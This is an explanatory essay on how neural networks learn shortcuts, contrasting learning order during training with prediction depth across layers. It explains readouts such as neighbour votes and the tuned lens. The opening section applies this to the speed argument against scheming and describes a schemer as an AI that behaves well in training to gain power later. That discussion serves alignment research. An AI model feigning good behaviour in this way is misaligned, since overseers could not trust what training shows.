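# Learning order and computational depth: two claims about shortcuts, and the speed argument against scheming

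## Two meanings of "fast", and the argument in which they are mixed up

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, using a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. People who study neural networks often say that networks prefer "fast" solutions. Some mean that a network gets simple things right early in its training. Others mean that a trained network needs only a few of its internal stages to reach an easy answer. These are different claims that require different evidence, but they are often both true, so they are easy to confuse. The confusion matters because "speed" also appears in an AI safety argument about whether training is likely to produce a system that behaves well only as a strategy for gaining power later.

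### Training a network and running it

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list, which it passes to the next layer. The first layer receives the network's input, and the last produces its output. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) writes a layer as a sum over units, which all apply the same kind of operation to the layer's input but have their own weights. In the simplest networks, a unit is a single artificial neuron. In the convolutional networks common in image recognition, it is a small filter that slides over the picture. In transformers, the design behind current language models, it may be an attention head, a component that lets one position in a text use information from the others. A network's width is the number of units in a layer, and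 its depth is the number of layers. Units in the same layer can all compute at the same time, but each layer needs the previous layer's output before it can start.

A forward pass is one run of an input through all the layers. An image classifier makes one forward pass per picture, and a language model makes one for each word or piece of a word it produces. The weights do not change during these passes.

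Training is what changes the weights. The network makes forward passes on examples that come with the right labels, and a formula, the loss, scores how far its outputs are from those labels. The training program then works out the gradient: for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight alone went up slightly. It moves each weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, with θ for the weights, L for the loss and η for a small step size,

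θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old).

That is one gradient step, and training may take many thousands of them. A gradient step usually adjusts the first and last layers at the same time, and every forward pass throughout training goes through all the layers. So the training procedure doesn't require a network to put what it learns first into its first layers, and any tendency to do so would be an empirical finding.

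Many settings of a network's weights would usually fit the training examples equally well. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that two networks can do equally well on the training set but compute their outputs in quite different ways, in which case they will also treat new inputs differently. A training method's tendency to pick one solution over others that fit the data equally well is its inductive bias. A preference for shallow computation, if there is one, would be an inductive bias. The order in which a network learns things describes the path training takes, and it matters to the finished network only so far as that path affects which solution training reaches.

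### The patch on the odd digits

Suppose someone trains a network to sort pictures of handwritten digits into even and odd, and every odd digit in the training pictures carries a small white patch. This example is an illustration from *Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023). The network can get the label from the shape of the digit or from the patch alone. Both rules give perfect results on the training pictures and on new test pictures from the same source, so an ordinary test can't distinguish them. But the patch rule fails if someone removes the patches or scatters them over odd and even digits alike.

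The patch is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. The shape of the digit is a core feature, meaning one that predicts the label both in training and after conditions change. Many authors call shortcuts "spurious features". *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) treats the two terms as largely synonymous, except that "spurious" more often refers to accidents of a badly built dataset and "shortcut" to features that a model easily comes to rely on.

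The second shade of meaning matters here because a network does not learn to use every false clue in its training data. Murali and colleagues give an example in which each picture of an even digit has a composite number printed in the corner and each picture of an odd digit has a prime. That clue is as reliable as the patch in the training data, but the network does not use it because telling primes from composites is much harder than recognizing the digit itself. Which clues are easy also depends on the network. If even digits have their patch at the bottom left and odd digits at the bottom right, a plain fully connected network can use the difference, but a network that cuts the picture into pieces and pools them without regard to position cannot.

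Real data also contain shortcuts. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a drain in an X-ray predicts the diagnosis. Murali and colleagues trained a network to detect collapsed lungs and measured how well it separated ill patients from healthy ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.94 when the ill patients had drains but 0.74 when they had none, and the patients without drains are the ones who still need the diagnosis.

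Two things that one might say about the patch on the odd digits are these:

(A) The network picks up the patch in the first training steps.

(B) The trained network needs only a few layers to use the patch.

Claim A is about the number of training steps, and claim B is about the number of layers. For a network with eighteen layers trained for 10,000 steps, claim A might mean that the network's answers already follow the patch by step 100. Claim B might mean that at step 10,000, when training is over, the activity after the second layer already determines the answer "odd", and the other sixteen layers still run but only pass it along.

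To check A, a researcher has to record when, during training, the network's answer on each picture stops changing. This is called the iteration learned. To check B, the researcher can wait until after training, then read a provisional answer off each layer and find the earliest layer from which all the answers match the final one. That layer is the prediction depth.

For simple patches, there is good reason to believe both claims. Murali and colleagues took small images of handwritten Japanese characters in ten classes and added a white patch to each image, in a position that depended on its class. A network trained on these images settled its answers at an average depth of 1.06 layers, compared with 5.25 for a network of the same design trained on the images without patches. On unpatched characters, the first network was right about 8% of the time, no better than guessing among ten classes,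 while the second was right about 98% of the time. In all their experiments with harmful shortcuts, the cluster of images settled in the first layers was visible within two passes through the training data. They still treat the two claims as separate premises and cite different earlier work for each. One premise is that the initial layers tend to learn easy features, and the other is that networks learn easy features much earlier in training than hard ones.

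Claim B also concerns only the layer at which the answer is settled. The harm a shortcut does may well be spread across more layers. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared networks trained on skewed and clean data, layer by layer, and found that no particular layers were responsible for the loss of accuracy. Shallow layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and deep layers mostly by losing the core feature.

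### Four combinations

Since steps and layers are separate counts, an answer can come early or late on either of them, and all four combinations are possible.

| | Settled in early layers | Settled in late layers |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned early in training** | Photographs typical of their class | Perhaps the first images learned with the "0-Hinge" loss |
| **Learned late in training** | Modular addition in a one-layer transformer | Photographs with a wrong label |

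The two kinds of photograph come from *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021), which measured both quantities on the same images and found that on average they rise together. Most of what is known about ordinary image classifiers therefore falls on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, and a reader of that literature could easily mistake the two quantities for one.

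The evidence for the other two cells is weaker. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied modular addition in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The task was clearly learned late, since their network began to get new sums right only after some 10,000 passes through its training data. The computation is shallow in the sense that the whole network has a single layer. The top right cell has the weakest example. Baldock and colleagues trained one network with an unusual loss, the 0-Hinge, and it classified its training images accurately only in its last layers. The network must have learned some of those images first, and it presumably settled on a class for most of these in its last layers too, but Baldock and colleagues did not report the learning order for that run.

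### Scheming, and a tempting chain of reasoning

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines a schemer as an AI system that performs well in training as a strategy for gaining power later, for itself or for other AI systems. Such a system would have to understand its training and have aims beyond the current task, and its good behaviour would not show what it would do once it saw a chance to act on those aims. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model, somewhat more capable than humans and aware of its situation, trained with the standard methods of the time. The speed argument is one reason to think scheming is less likely. A schemer has to do reasoning that other models can skip, because it must work out that doing well in training serves its long-term aim and must keep checking whether to stop pretending. A review of the early discussion, *getting up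 to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, compares a worker who just wants to do the task with one who is also thinking about how impressing the boss might lead to getting the boss's job. If training disfavours models that use extra computation for such reasoning, it disfavours schemers.

Put the patched digits next to this argument and a chain of reasoning suggests itself:

1. Networks learn shortcuts fast.
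2. So networks favour fast computation.
3. So training disfavours schemers.

Each line sounds like a restatement of the one before, but the meaning of "fast" changes. In line 1 it refers to the number of gradient steps, and in line 2 to the number of layers, or operations of some kind, in a forward pass. Getting from line 1 to line 2 requires the further premises that what a network learns in few steps it also computes in few layers, and that what it learns early survives until training ends. Describing both kinds of speed as a preference for simplicity doesn't establish the first premise. Zhang and colleagues explain why training can pass through simple solutions before complex ones in a wide range of architectures, but by "simple" they mean that a network with few units per layer could express the solution. Their explanation therefore implies that early solutions are narrow, but leaves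 open whether they are shallow.

The step from line 2 to line 3 also assumes that the schemer's extra reasoning uses the same resource that networks tend to minimise. This is not obvious. A network that detects the patch in two layers, when reading the digit would have taken ten, uses the shallower of two ways to get the label. A schemer may get the label in the same way as an honest model and do extra reasoning as well. A preference for shallower ways to get the label could exist without any pressure against that extra reasoning.

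Something close to the first two lines of the chain appears in *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a post from a 2023 research programme in AI safety. The post starts from the premise that gradient descent is greedy: at each stage it takes the easiest available improvement and then builds on what it has. It infers that training will tend to find combinations of shallow circuits and heuristics (a circuit is a part of the network that does one identifiable job). It likens the resulting bias to a preference for low depth, "and therefore also to speed priors that incorporate depth". A speed prior is a preference for programs that take less computation to run. The post draws no conclusion about schemers, and it concedes two points that weaken its comparison. Later circuits can take the outputs of earlier ones as inputs, so a greedy process may eventually build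 a long sequential computation out of small pieces. People who write about the speed prior also do not all mean the same thing by it.

The older discussion also connects speed with shortcuts. One concern that *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* credits to the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger is that a preference for fast programs would encourage shortcuts and so produce models that fail badly in unfamiliar conditions. "Fast" here refers to how long a program takes to run from beginning to end, not to the order in which things are learned.

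The next section examines line 1. The four sections after that cover the step to line 2. They explain how to measure depth, then discuss whether training favours shallow computation at all, and finally how far learning order and depth go together and where they don't. The step to line 3 depends on what "speed" means in the speed argument, which the last two sections before the conclusion discuss.

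## Learning order: what a network gets right first

Checking line 1 of that chain, that networks learn shortcuts fast, requires observing a network while it trains. A researcher pauses training at intervals and records the network's answers to find the iteration learned, which is the step after which an answer no longer changes.

Here is a made-up record for two photographs over 800 steps.

| Step | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 |
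|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Photograph of a cat** | dog | cat | dog | dog | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| **Photograph of a horse** | cat | deer | deer | deer | deer | deer | deer | deer |

The network's final answer on the first photograph is "cat". It gives this answer at step 200, has switched to a different one by step 300, and gives "cat" consistently from step 500 on. The iteration learned is therefore 500, although the true value could be anywhere from 401 to 500 because answers are recorded every 100 steps. On the second photograph, the network settles on "deer" at step 200, so the iteration learned is 200. The iteration learned measures when an answer becomes stable, whether or not the answer is correct.

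The definition goes back to Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, though they tracked correct answers instead of final ones. They call a switch from wrong to right a learning event and a switch from right to wrong a forgetting event. The cat has learning events at steps 200 and 500 and a forgetting event at step 300, and the horse has no events. If the network ends up right about an example, the iteration learned is normally the last learning event, and the first may come much earlier. When Toneva and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, only 31.3% of the training images stayed right in all five runs once the network had first learned them, compared with 91.7% for handwritten digits. Dating learning by the first correct answer would therefore give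 too early a date for many photographs.

### Examples and functions

The iteration learned puts examples in order, but much of the literature is about the order in which networks learn functions, meaning rules such as "white patch, so odd" or "this shape, so odd". Suppose a network trained on the patched digits picks up the patch rule by step 100 and the shape rule by step 5,000. Both rules give "odd" for a patched 7, so the network gives that answer from step 100 onwards. The iteration learned is 100, and the record doesn't show that the network learned a second rule later. To find when the network learned the shape rule, a researcher needs pictures on which the two rules disagree, such as a 7 without its patch, or a simpler reference model to compare the network with at each step.

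"Shortcuts come first" is a claim about functions, so a list of early-learned examples is only indirect evidence for it.

### Simple functions first

Large networks can fit a training set with random labels, which they can do only by memorizing it. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) studied the course of training to find out why networks don't simply memorize real data too. They trained a small network 100 times, each time for a single pass through the data, with new starting weights and a new order of examples. On real data, the network got many examples right in nearly every run and many others wrong in nearly every run. When random noise replaced the images, the differences in how often the network got each example right were about as large as chance would produce. With real images and random labels, the differences were somewhat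 larger, so the network may have found some shared patterns even there.

In another experiment, Arpit and colleagues gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images. Accuracy on new, correctly labelled images peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell as it fitted the random labels. Changes too small for a person to notice could also flip the network's answer on a growing share of images. Arpit and colleagues treat this share as a measure of complexity, because it is high when the boundaries between classes run close to many images.

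"Simple" is a loose word, and Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, gave it a meaning that one can test. They measured how much of a half-trained network's success a linear classifier can account for. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight, adds up the results and answers according to whether the total exceeds a threshold. Write Y for the true label, F for the network's answer and L for the linear classifier's answer. The mutual information I(F; Y) measures how much one can infer about the label from the network's answer, and I(F; Y | L) measures how much the network's answer adds for someone who already has L. The part of the network's success that the linear classifier explains is then

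μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L).

If μ equals I(F; Y), the network's answer gives no information about the label beyond what L gives. One of their tasks was to tell the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five. When the network first did as well as the linear classifier, μ was 0.80 of I(F; Y). For an equally informative control classifier that made its errors at random, it was 0.31. Part of the gap arises because, for this task, they searched for the linear classifier that best fitted the network at that step. But there was no guarantee that any linear classifier would fit it so well. Later in training the network did better than the linear classifier, but μ did not shrink, so the network had kept what it learned first.

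Nakkiran and colleagues also replaced the linear classifier with convolutional networks of two, four and six layers, and compared these with an 18-layer network in training. The small networks, too, explained nearly all of the large one's early success, and the shallower ones fell behind sooner. Because the small networks are separate models used for comparison, this result doesn't show that the large network starts by using its first two layers and then brings in more. Early in training, the large network gives much the same answers as a two-layer network would, but it may spread that computation over all 18 layers. Nakkiran and colleagues themselves doubt that the number of layers is quite the right measure of simplicity.

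Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, used frequency as the measure. They trained a six-layer network to reproduce a curve made of ten sine waves, ranging from 5 to 50 cycles over the interval. The network learned the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave had ten times the amplitude of the slowest. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) still present this "spectral bias" as a basic property of deep networks. However, when the inputs lie on a curved path through a larger space, high frequencies become easier to learn as the path becomes more convoluted, so the difficulty of learning a given frequency depends on how the data are laid out as well as on the network.

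### An order that different networks share

Learning order is worth studying because it depends on more than luck with the starting weights. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 networks of one design, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, which contains more than a million labelled photographs. At many points in training, they recorded what share of the networks classified each photograph correctly. The share was mostly close to 0 or 1. On a typical photograph, nearly all the networks failed until, within a short stretch of training, nearly all of them succeeded. If the networks had learned independently, the share for any given photograph would have been about half at the point when each network classified half of the photographs correctly.

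They then averaged each photograph's share over all of training, which gives a high score to photographs that networks learn early. The scores from two separate groups of ResNet-50 networks correlated at 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and another design, DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and the much weaker AlexNet. ResNet-50 first learned what AlexNet learned, then learned more. Networks of the same design also agreed on the order when Hacohen and colleagues varied the number of layers, the training method or the starting weights.

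This order depends on both the data and the networks. AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers and uses no neural network, learned the CIFAR-10 images in an order that had a correlation of only 0.35 with the networks' order. Hacohen and colleagues also made the common order disappear by training networks on artificial images of striped patches in 12 overlapping classes, points from two heavily overlapping random clouds, and photographs of small mammals with shuffled labels. The networks could still learn these training sets. Hacohen and colleagues found no real dataset on which the common order disappeared, and they did not explain why particular examples are easy.

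For language models, researchers usually track skills, so they observe the order in which a model learns functions. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) followed nine models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights. When a skill appeared varied from model to model, but the sequence was consistent across families, with simpler skills appearing before the complex ones that build on them. Models learn grammar early. All four models in *Logic Before Language* (2026) improved quickly to about 80% on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. What a model learns before it sees ordinary text can also affect how well it learns later. The model that started with material from logic averaged 87.4% over 17 tasks at the end of training, compared with 77.3% for the one that started with ordinary text.

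### Strong patterns first: a case one can solve exactly

These observations don't explain why an order arises at all. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a network simple enough to solve with pen and paper. It has one hidden layer, meaning a layer between input and output, and its units only multiply by weights and add. Its output is W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are the two sets of weights. Each input stands for an item (canary, salmon, oak or rose), and the network has to produce the item's properties: whether it can move, fly or swim, and whether it has bark or petals.

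The associations between items and properties break down into separate patterns. One divides animals from plants, since the canary and the salmon can move while the oak and the rose cannot. Another divides the canary from the salmon. Each pattern has a strength s, which is larger when the pattern accounts for more of the data. The animal–plant pattern is stronger than the bird–fish pattern.

Let a be the amount of a pattern that the network currently reproduces. It starts near zero and reaches s when the network has learned the pattern completely. Within the network, the pattern passes through one effective weight in each layer, say u in the first and w in the second, so that a = uw. Gradient descent changes each of these in proportion to the other one and to the error that remains:

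du/dt = w(s − a)/T and dw/dt = u(s − a)/T.

T is a time constant, and it is larger when the training steps are smaller. If u and w start out equal they stay equal, so u² = w² = a. The product rule then gives

da/dt = w · du/dt + u · dw/dt = 2a(s − a)/T.

The factor (s − a) makes learning stop once no error is left. The factor a makes it slow to start, because a pattern that hardly gets through the network produces hardly any change in the weights. While a is tiny, the equation is close to da/dt = 2sa/T, which is exponential growth at a rate proportional to s. The full solution is an S-shaped curve. From a starting value a₀, it reaches half its final height at

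t = (T/2s) · ln(s/a₀ − 1).

For example, if two patterns have strengths 4 and 1 and both start from 0.001, the formula gives (T/8) · ln 3999, or about 1.04T, for the strong one and (T/2) · ln 999, or about 3.45T, for the weak one. At 1.61T, the strong pattern has reached 99% of its strength and the weak one about 2%.

In between, the network treats items as alike that it will later tell apart. For a while, it predicts more and more strongly that a salmon can fly, because it learns that salmon are animals before it learns what separates them from canaries. So an answer can get worse and then better without any change in the training data.

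Both patterns pass through the same two sets of weights, but the weak one takes more than three times as long to learn, so depth cannot explain the order. The hidden layer still matters, because it introduces the factor a that slows learning of the weak pattern. Without that layer, each pattern passes through a single weight, and the equation becomes da/dt = (s − a)/T.

| Strength of pattern | Half-learned with one hidden layer | Half-learned with no hidden layer |
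|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04T | 0.69T |
| 1 | 3.45T | 0.69T |

This order therefore requires a hidden layer, but the network uses that layer equally for the strong pattern and the weak one. A starting value of 0.1 would change the two times to 0.46T and 1.10T, keeping the order but narrowing the gap.

Real networks are not linear, but Saxe and colleagues point out that a nonlinear network from earlier work, trained on animals and plants, went through the same sequence, separating animals from plants first, then birds from fish, and individual items last. Their solution also assumes that the inputs are close to uncorrelated, whereas pixels in a photograph are correlated. *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* (2022) describes a result by Hacohen and Weinshall that correlations among the inputs govern how fast deep and wide linear networks learn.

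### When shortcuts come first

The linear network learns a shortcut the same way it learns any other pattern, so if the shortcut comes first, that is because it is strong. In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) proved something similar for a nonlinear network with one hidden layer, trained on examples that are each the sum of a core feature, a shortcut feature and noise. In its first training steps, such a network behaves almost like a linear one, and each feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to the number of steps. For the core feature, the growth rate depends on the feature's squared size times the number of examples in the class. For the shortcut, it depends on the feature's squared size times how many more examples carry the shortcut inside the class than outside it.

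Suppose the class has 500 examples, 475 of which carry the shortcut, and 25 examples of the other class carry it too. The surplus is 450. A shortcut the same size as the core feature would then grow slightly more slowly, because it is less reliable. A shortcut twice the size would grow at a rate of 4 × 450 = 1,800, against 500 for the core feature, which is 3.6 times as fast.

A second theorem covers the end of the nearly linear phase. If the shortcut is much less noisy for its size than the core feature, and exceptions to it are rare, the shortcut almost alone determines the output on examples where it holds. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with coloured digits, where 99.5% of the training images in a class share a colour. For the first two passes through the data, the output depended almost entirely on colour. After ordinary training, the network's accuracy on its worst combination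 of digit and colour was 0%. They raised this to 83% by using the early outputs to find the exceptions and showing the network those examples more often.

That remedy depends on the network learning the shortcut clearly before the core feature, which often doesn't happen. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, built artificial data in which they could set the difficulty of both features. Each input is a string of +1s and −1s, and one group of positions determines the shortcut while another determines the core feature. In the runs they compare, the two features agreed on 90% of the examples. When each feature was the product of the values in its group, with 4 positions for the shortcut and 10 for the core feature, the network learned the shortcut early and the core feature clearly later. They also tried "staircase" functions, which depend on sums of the form x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃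 and so on. With 7 terms for the shortcut and 14 for the core feature, the network learned both at the same time.

The staircase structure probably explains the difference. The first term of the core feature is a single position, which is no harder to learn than the first term of the shortcut, and learning each term helps with the next. The network learns a function part by part, so it may learn the easy parts of a hard function as early as those of an easy one. On the staircase data and on a difficult set of images, methods that look for exceptions early in training, including the one by Yang and colleagues, mostly picked the wrong examples and did not improve accuracy on the worst group. Qiu and colleagues add that the popular test datasets have shortcuts much simpler than their core features. Line 1 of the chain therefore holds for shortcuts that are much easier than the core feature,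 and the usual datasets make it look more general than it is.

Learning a shortcut first also slows the learning of the core feature. If the shortcut agrees with the core feature on a share λ of the examples, by one of their calculations the gradient towards the core feature drops to 4λ(1 − λ) of its normal size once the network has learned the shortcut. That is 36% for λ = 0.9 and about 4% for λ = 0.99. Even at 0.99, the network in their experiments eventually learned the core feature perfectly. These networks saw fresh examples throughout training, so they could not fit the exceptions by memorizing them, as a network with a fixed training set can. When the correlation was strong, one could still decode the shortcut from the last hidden layer long after the network's answers had begun to follow the core feature.

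### What sets the order

In the linear network and in Yang and colleagues' first theorem, a feature is learned early if its signal is strong, and that strength depends on the size of the feature and the number of examples that support it. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, build a general account on the number of examples. Every training example has its own gradient, and a training step follows the average. Gradients add up where examples agree, and otherwise stay small or cancel out. In one of their toy cases, four training examples each have one input of their own and share another. In the average gradient, the shared input counts for 1 and each private input for 1/4, so the weight on the shared input grows four times as fast. Adding a second layer of weights widens this lead, through the same feedback between layers that slows the weak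 pattern in the linear network.

To test the idea, Chatterjee and Zielinski took half a million ImageNet photographs that a ResNet-50 reliably learns early and half a million that it learns late. Gradients were more closely aligned among the early photographs. This could still have been a side effect of some property of the individual photographs, such as a larger gradient, so they also trained networks on one photograph at a time. Early and late photographs then took about the same number of steps to learn. A photograph seems to be easy because of what it has in common with the others.

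They also changed the training method, replacing the average gradient with the median of the gradients from three small batches, which weakens any direction that only a few examples support. When they replaced half the images with noise, a network trained the ordinary way learned the real images first and the noise later, while one trained with the median learned the real images but never the noise. The same account fits Hacohen and colleagues' finding that networks no longer learn examples in the same order when the labels are random, since the gradients of different examples then have little in common.

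Signal size cannot fully explain why networks learn low frequencies before high ones. In Rahaman and colleagues' experiment, the network learned the fast waves last even when they had ten times the amplitude. Rahaman and colleagues suggest that this happens because a training step changes the high-frequency parts of a network's function less than the low-frequency parts. Chatterjee and Zielinski think that agreement between gradients might explain this too, but leave the question to future work.

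They are more sceptical of the idea that training tries out functions in order of complexity. If it did, they argue, the late examples would be the ones close to the boundaries between classes, and a network trained only on those should classify the early examples easily. But such a network got 17% of the early photographs right, compared with 71% for a network trained on other early photographs. This counts against one explanation of why simple functions come first, but not against the observations of what networks do during training.

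## Computational depth: how to tell in which layer an answer is settled

To test line 2 of the chain, that networks favour fast computation, a researcher has to find the layer in which a trained network's answer is settled. But the network gives an answer only at its last layer. The intermediate layers produce lists of numbers, so the researcher has to choose a rule, called a readout, that turns such a list into "cat" or "dog". Most of the trouble with measuring depth comes from this choice.

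### A vote among neighbours

Baldock and colleagues chose a readout that does almost no learning of its own. At each layer, it finds the training images that the network represents most like the image in question and takes a vote among them. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Run every training image through the trained network and record its activity, meaning the list of numbers that comes out of each layer. The raw pixels count as layer 0.
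2. Run the image of interest through the network and record its activity in the same way.
3. At each layer, find the 30 training images whose activity is closest to that of the image. The most common class among them is the provisional answer at that layer.
4. Find the earliest layer from which every provisional answer equals the network's final answer. This is the prediction depth.

In symbols, if r_m(x) is the provisional answer for image x at layer m and f(x) is the network's final answer, then

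depth(x) = the smallest ℓ such that r_m(x) = f(x) for every m ≥ ℓ.

The choice of 30 neighbours matters little, since votes among 3 or 10 were about as accurate. In fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, even the readout at the last layer differs from the network's answer, so the image gets no depth.

Here are three made-up photographs in a network with six layers.

| | Pixels | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Prediction depth |
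|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ship** | plane | plane | ship | ship | ship | ship | ship | 2 |
| **Truck** | car | truck | truck | truck | car | truck | truck | 5 |
| **Deer** | horse | horse | horse | horse | horse | horse | horse | 0 |

The readouts for the truck give the final answer from layer 1 onwards, except at layer 4, where the readout goes back to "car", so the depth is 5. The depth does not depend on how close each vote was. If 16 of the 30 neighbours at layer 4 were cars and 14 were trucks, replacing two of the cars with trucks would have changed the depth from 5 to 1. An average over many images or many networks is therefore more reliable than the depth of one image in one network. The deer has a depth of 0 even though the network gets it wrong, because prediction depth, like the iteration learned, is measured against the network's own answer.

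The unit of depth also differs between networks, so a depth of 4 in VGG16 represents a different amount of computation from a depth of 4 in ResNet18. In VGG16, which has 16 layers, Baldock and colleagues put a readout after each convolution and one at the output, so the largest possible depth is 14. In ResNet18, they put one after each block of two convolutions.

With those reservations, the measure passes some basic checks. Average depth rises from pictures of clothes to house numbers, then to CIFAR-10 and to CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and most people would rank the difficulty of the four tasks in the same way. The depths of individual images are similar from one training run to the next. They also agree between designs, and more closely between ResNet18 and VGG16, which are both convolutional, than between VGG16 and a fully connected network. Answers with a low depth are more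 likely to be right, and other networks trained on different parts of the data are more likely to give the same answer. (Effective depth, which the next section uses, is a related measure that gives one number for a whole training set.)

### One image, two depths

The same image can have two prediction depths, one in networks that trained on it and another in networks that did not. For each network architecture and dataset, Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks, each on a random 90% of the images, so each image was missing from about 25 of the training sets. They averaged each image's depth separately over the two groups of networks.

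A network trained on an image has usually learned to give the image its label from the training data, so the depth measures how many layers the network takes to group the image with others that have the same label. If the network was not trained on the image, its answer depends on what it learned from other images, and the depth measures how many layers it takes to reach that answer. The two depths are typically similar when most networks not trained on the image classify it correctly, but can differ widely when most get it wrong.

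Combining low and high values gives four extreme types of image, which Baldock and colleagues illustrate with the class "bird" in CIFAR-10.

| | Low depth when in the training set | High depth when in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| **Low depth when held out** | Easy: small garden birds | Looks like a different class: birds in flight against a blue background |
| **High depth when held out** | Ambiguous without its label: ostriches | Ambiguous: unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

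A photograph of a bird in a blue sky looks like one of an aeroplane, so a network that has not trained on it settles on "airplane" within a few layers. A network that has trained on it learns to answer "bird", but its early layers still group the photograph with aeroplanes, and only its late layers separate it from them. Mislabelled photographs behave the same way. The table of four combinations in the first section lists them as settled in late layers, but that is true only for networks that trained on them. Other networks tend to settle them early, on the class they look like.

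The ostrich type is the reverse. A network that trained on such an image easily connects it to other birds, perhaps because the image resembles two classes and the label determines which one it belongs to. Without the label, the early layers place the image in its true class with moderate confidence, but the later layers misclassify it.

For each of the 100 CIFAR-10 images closest to this extreme, Baldock and colleagues compared the final answer of a ResNet18 that had not trained on the image with the vote among the image's neighbours at layer 4. The final answer was right for 25% of the images, and the layer-4 vote was right for 98%.

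Part of that gap comes from how they chose the images. A high depth when an image is held out means that some earlier readout disagrees with the final answer, and a low depth when it is in the training set means that the early layers easily connect it with its true class. On images that meet both conditions, the early layers are likely to be right and the whole network wrong. Finding these images also requires their labels, so nobody could use the method directly on new photographs. Baldock and colleagues do not recommend doing without the later layers, and they would not expect a network with its later layers frozen to do well on new images. But the result shows that the right answer can be available at layer 4 of a network whose final answer is wrong.

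### Reading a language model halfway

A vote among neighbours would be clumsy for a language model, which chooses among tens of thousands of words or pieces of words. The design of transformers offers another way in. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running list of numbers, h:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + F_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)),

where F_ℓ is the computation of layer ℓ. After the last layer, the model rescales the list, an operation written N here, and multiplies it by a matrix W, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The running list has the same length after every layer, so one can apply this last step early:

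p_ℓ = softmax(W · N(h_ℓ)).

This is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It gives the answer the model would reach if the layers after ℓ added nothing.

In practice, those layers do add something, and part of what they add is the same for every text. Suppose the running list had only two numbers, a score for "Paris" and a score for "London". It stands at (2, 3) after layer 5, and the remaining layers add (4, 0) for every text. The model ends at (6, 3) and answers "Paris". Nothing after layer 5 depends on the text, so the answer is fixed by then, yet the logit lens at layer 5 gives "London". Real models also store information in somewhat different directions at different layers, so the last step can misread what an earlier layer stored. On two small models, BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M, the logit lens at many layers gives a very high probability to the word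 the model has just read.

The tuned lens corrects for both problems by transforming the list before the last step:

p_ℓ = softmax(W · N(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)).

The list b_ℓ makes up for constant additions, such as the (4, 0) in the example, and the matrix A_ℓ makes up for the change of directions. Each layer has its own A_ℓ and b_ℓ, which come from training while the model's weights stay fixed. If p_L is the model's actual output, the training minimizes the average over many texts of

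D(p_L ‖ p_ℓ) = Σ p_L(w) · log( p_L(w) / p_ℓ(w) ),

where the sum runs over all words w in the vocabulary. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the lens gives exactly the model's probabilities. The training target is the model's output, whether or not the model is right. A lens trained to predict the word that really comes next might learn facts about language that the model itself had missed, and this choice of target removes the incentive.

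With either lens, the prediction depth is the earliest layer from which the lens's top-ranked word always matches the model's own. Some text is settled early. When Pythia 12B, a model with 12 billion weights, is given the words "It was the best of times", the tuned lens predicts the continuation with high confidence from early layers on, which suggests that the model has partly memorized the passage. Networks also have to memorize wrongly labelled photographs, but they settle those in late layers, so memorized answers can be settled early or late. The number of repetitions may explain the difference, since a famous opening probably occurs many times in the training data.

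### Readable, computed and used

If a readout gives "Paris" at layer 5 and at every later layer, the answer is readable from layer 5 onward. Concluding that the model works out the answer in five layers and then passes it along requires two further claims, that the network computed the answer by layer 5 without help from the readout and that the later layers use it.

An answer can be read out at any layer if the readout is powerful enough. A copy of all the remaining layers, for example, would reproduce the network's output perfectly, and every image would then have a depth of 0. Depth is therefore meaningful only relative to a limit on how much computation the readout may do.

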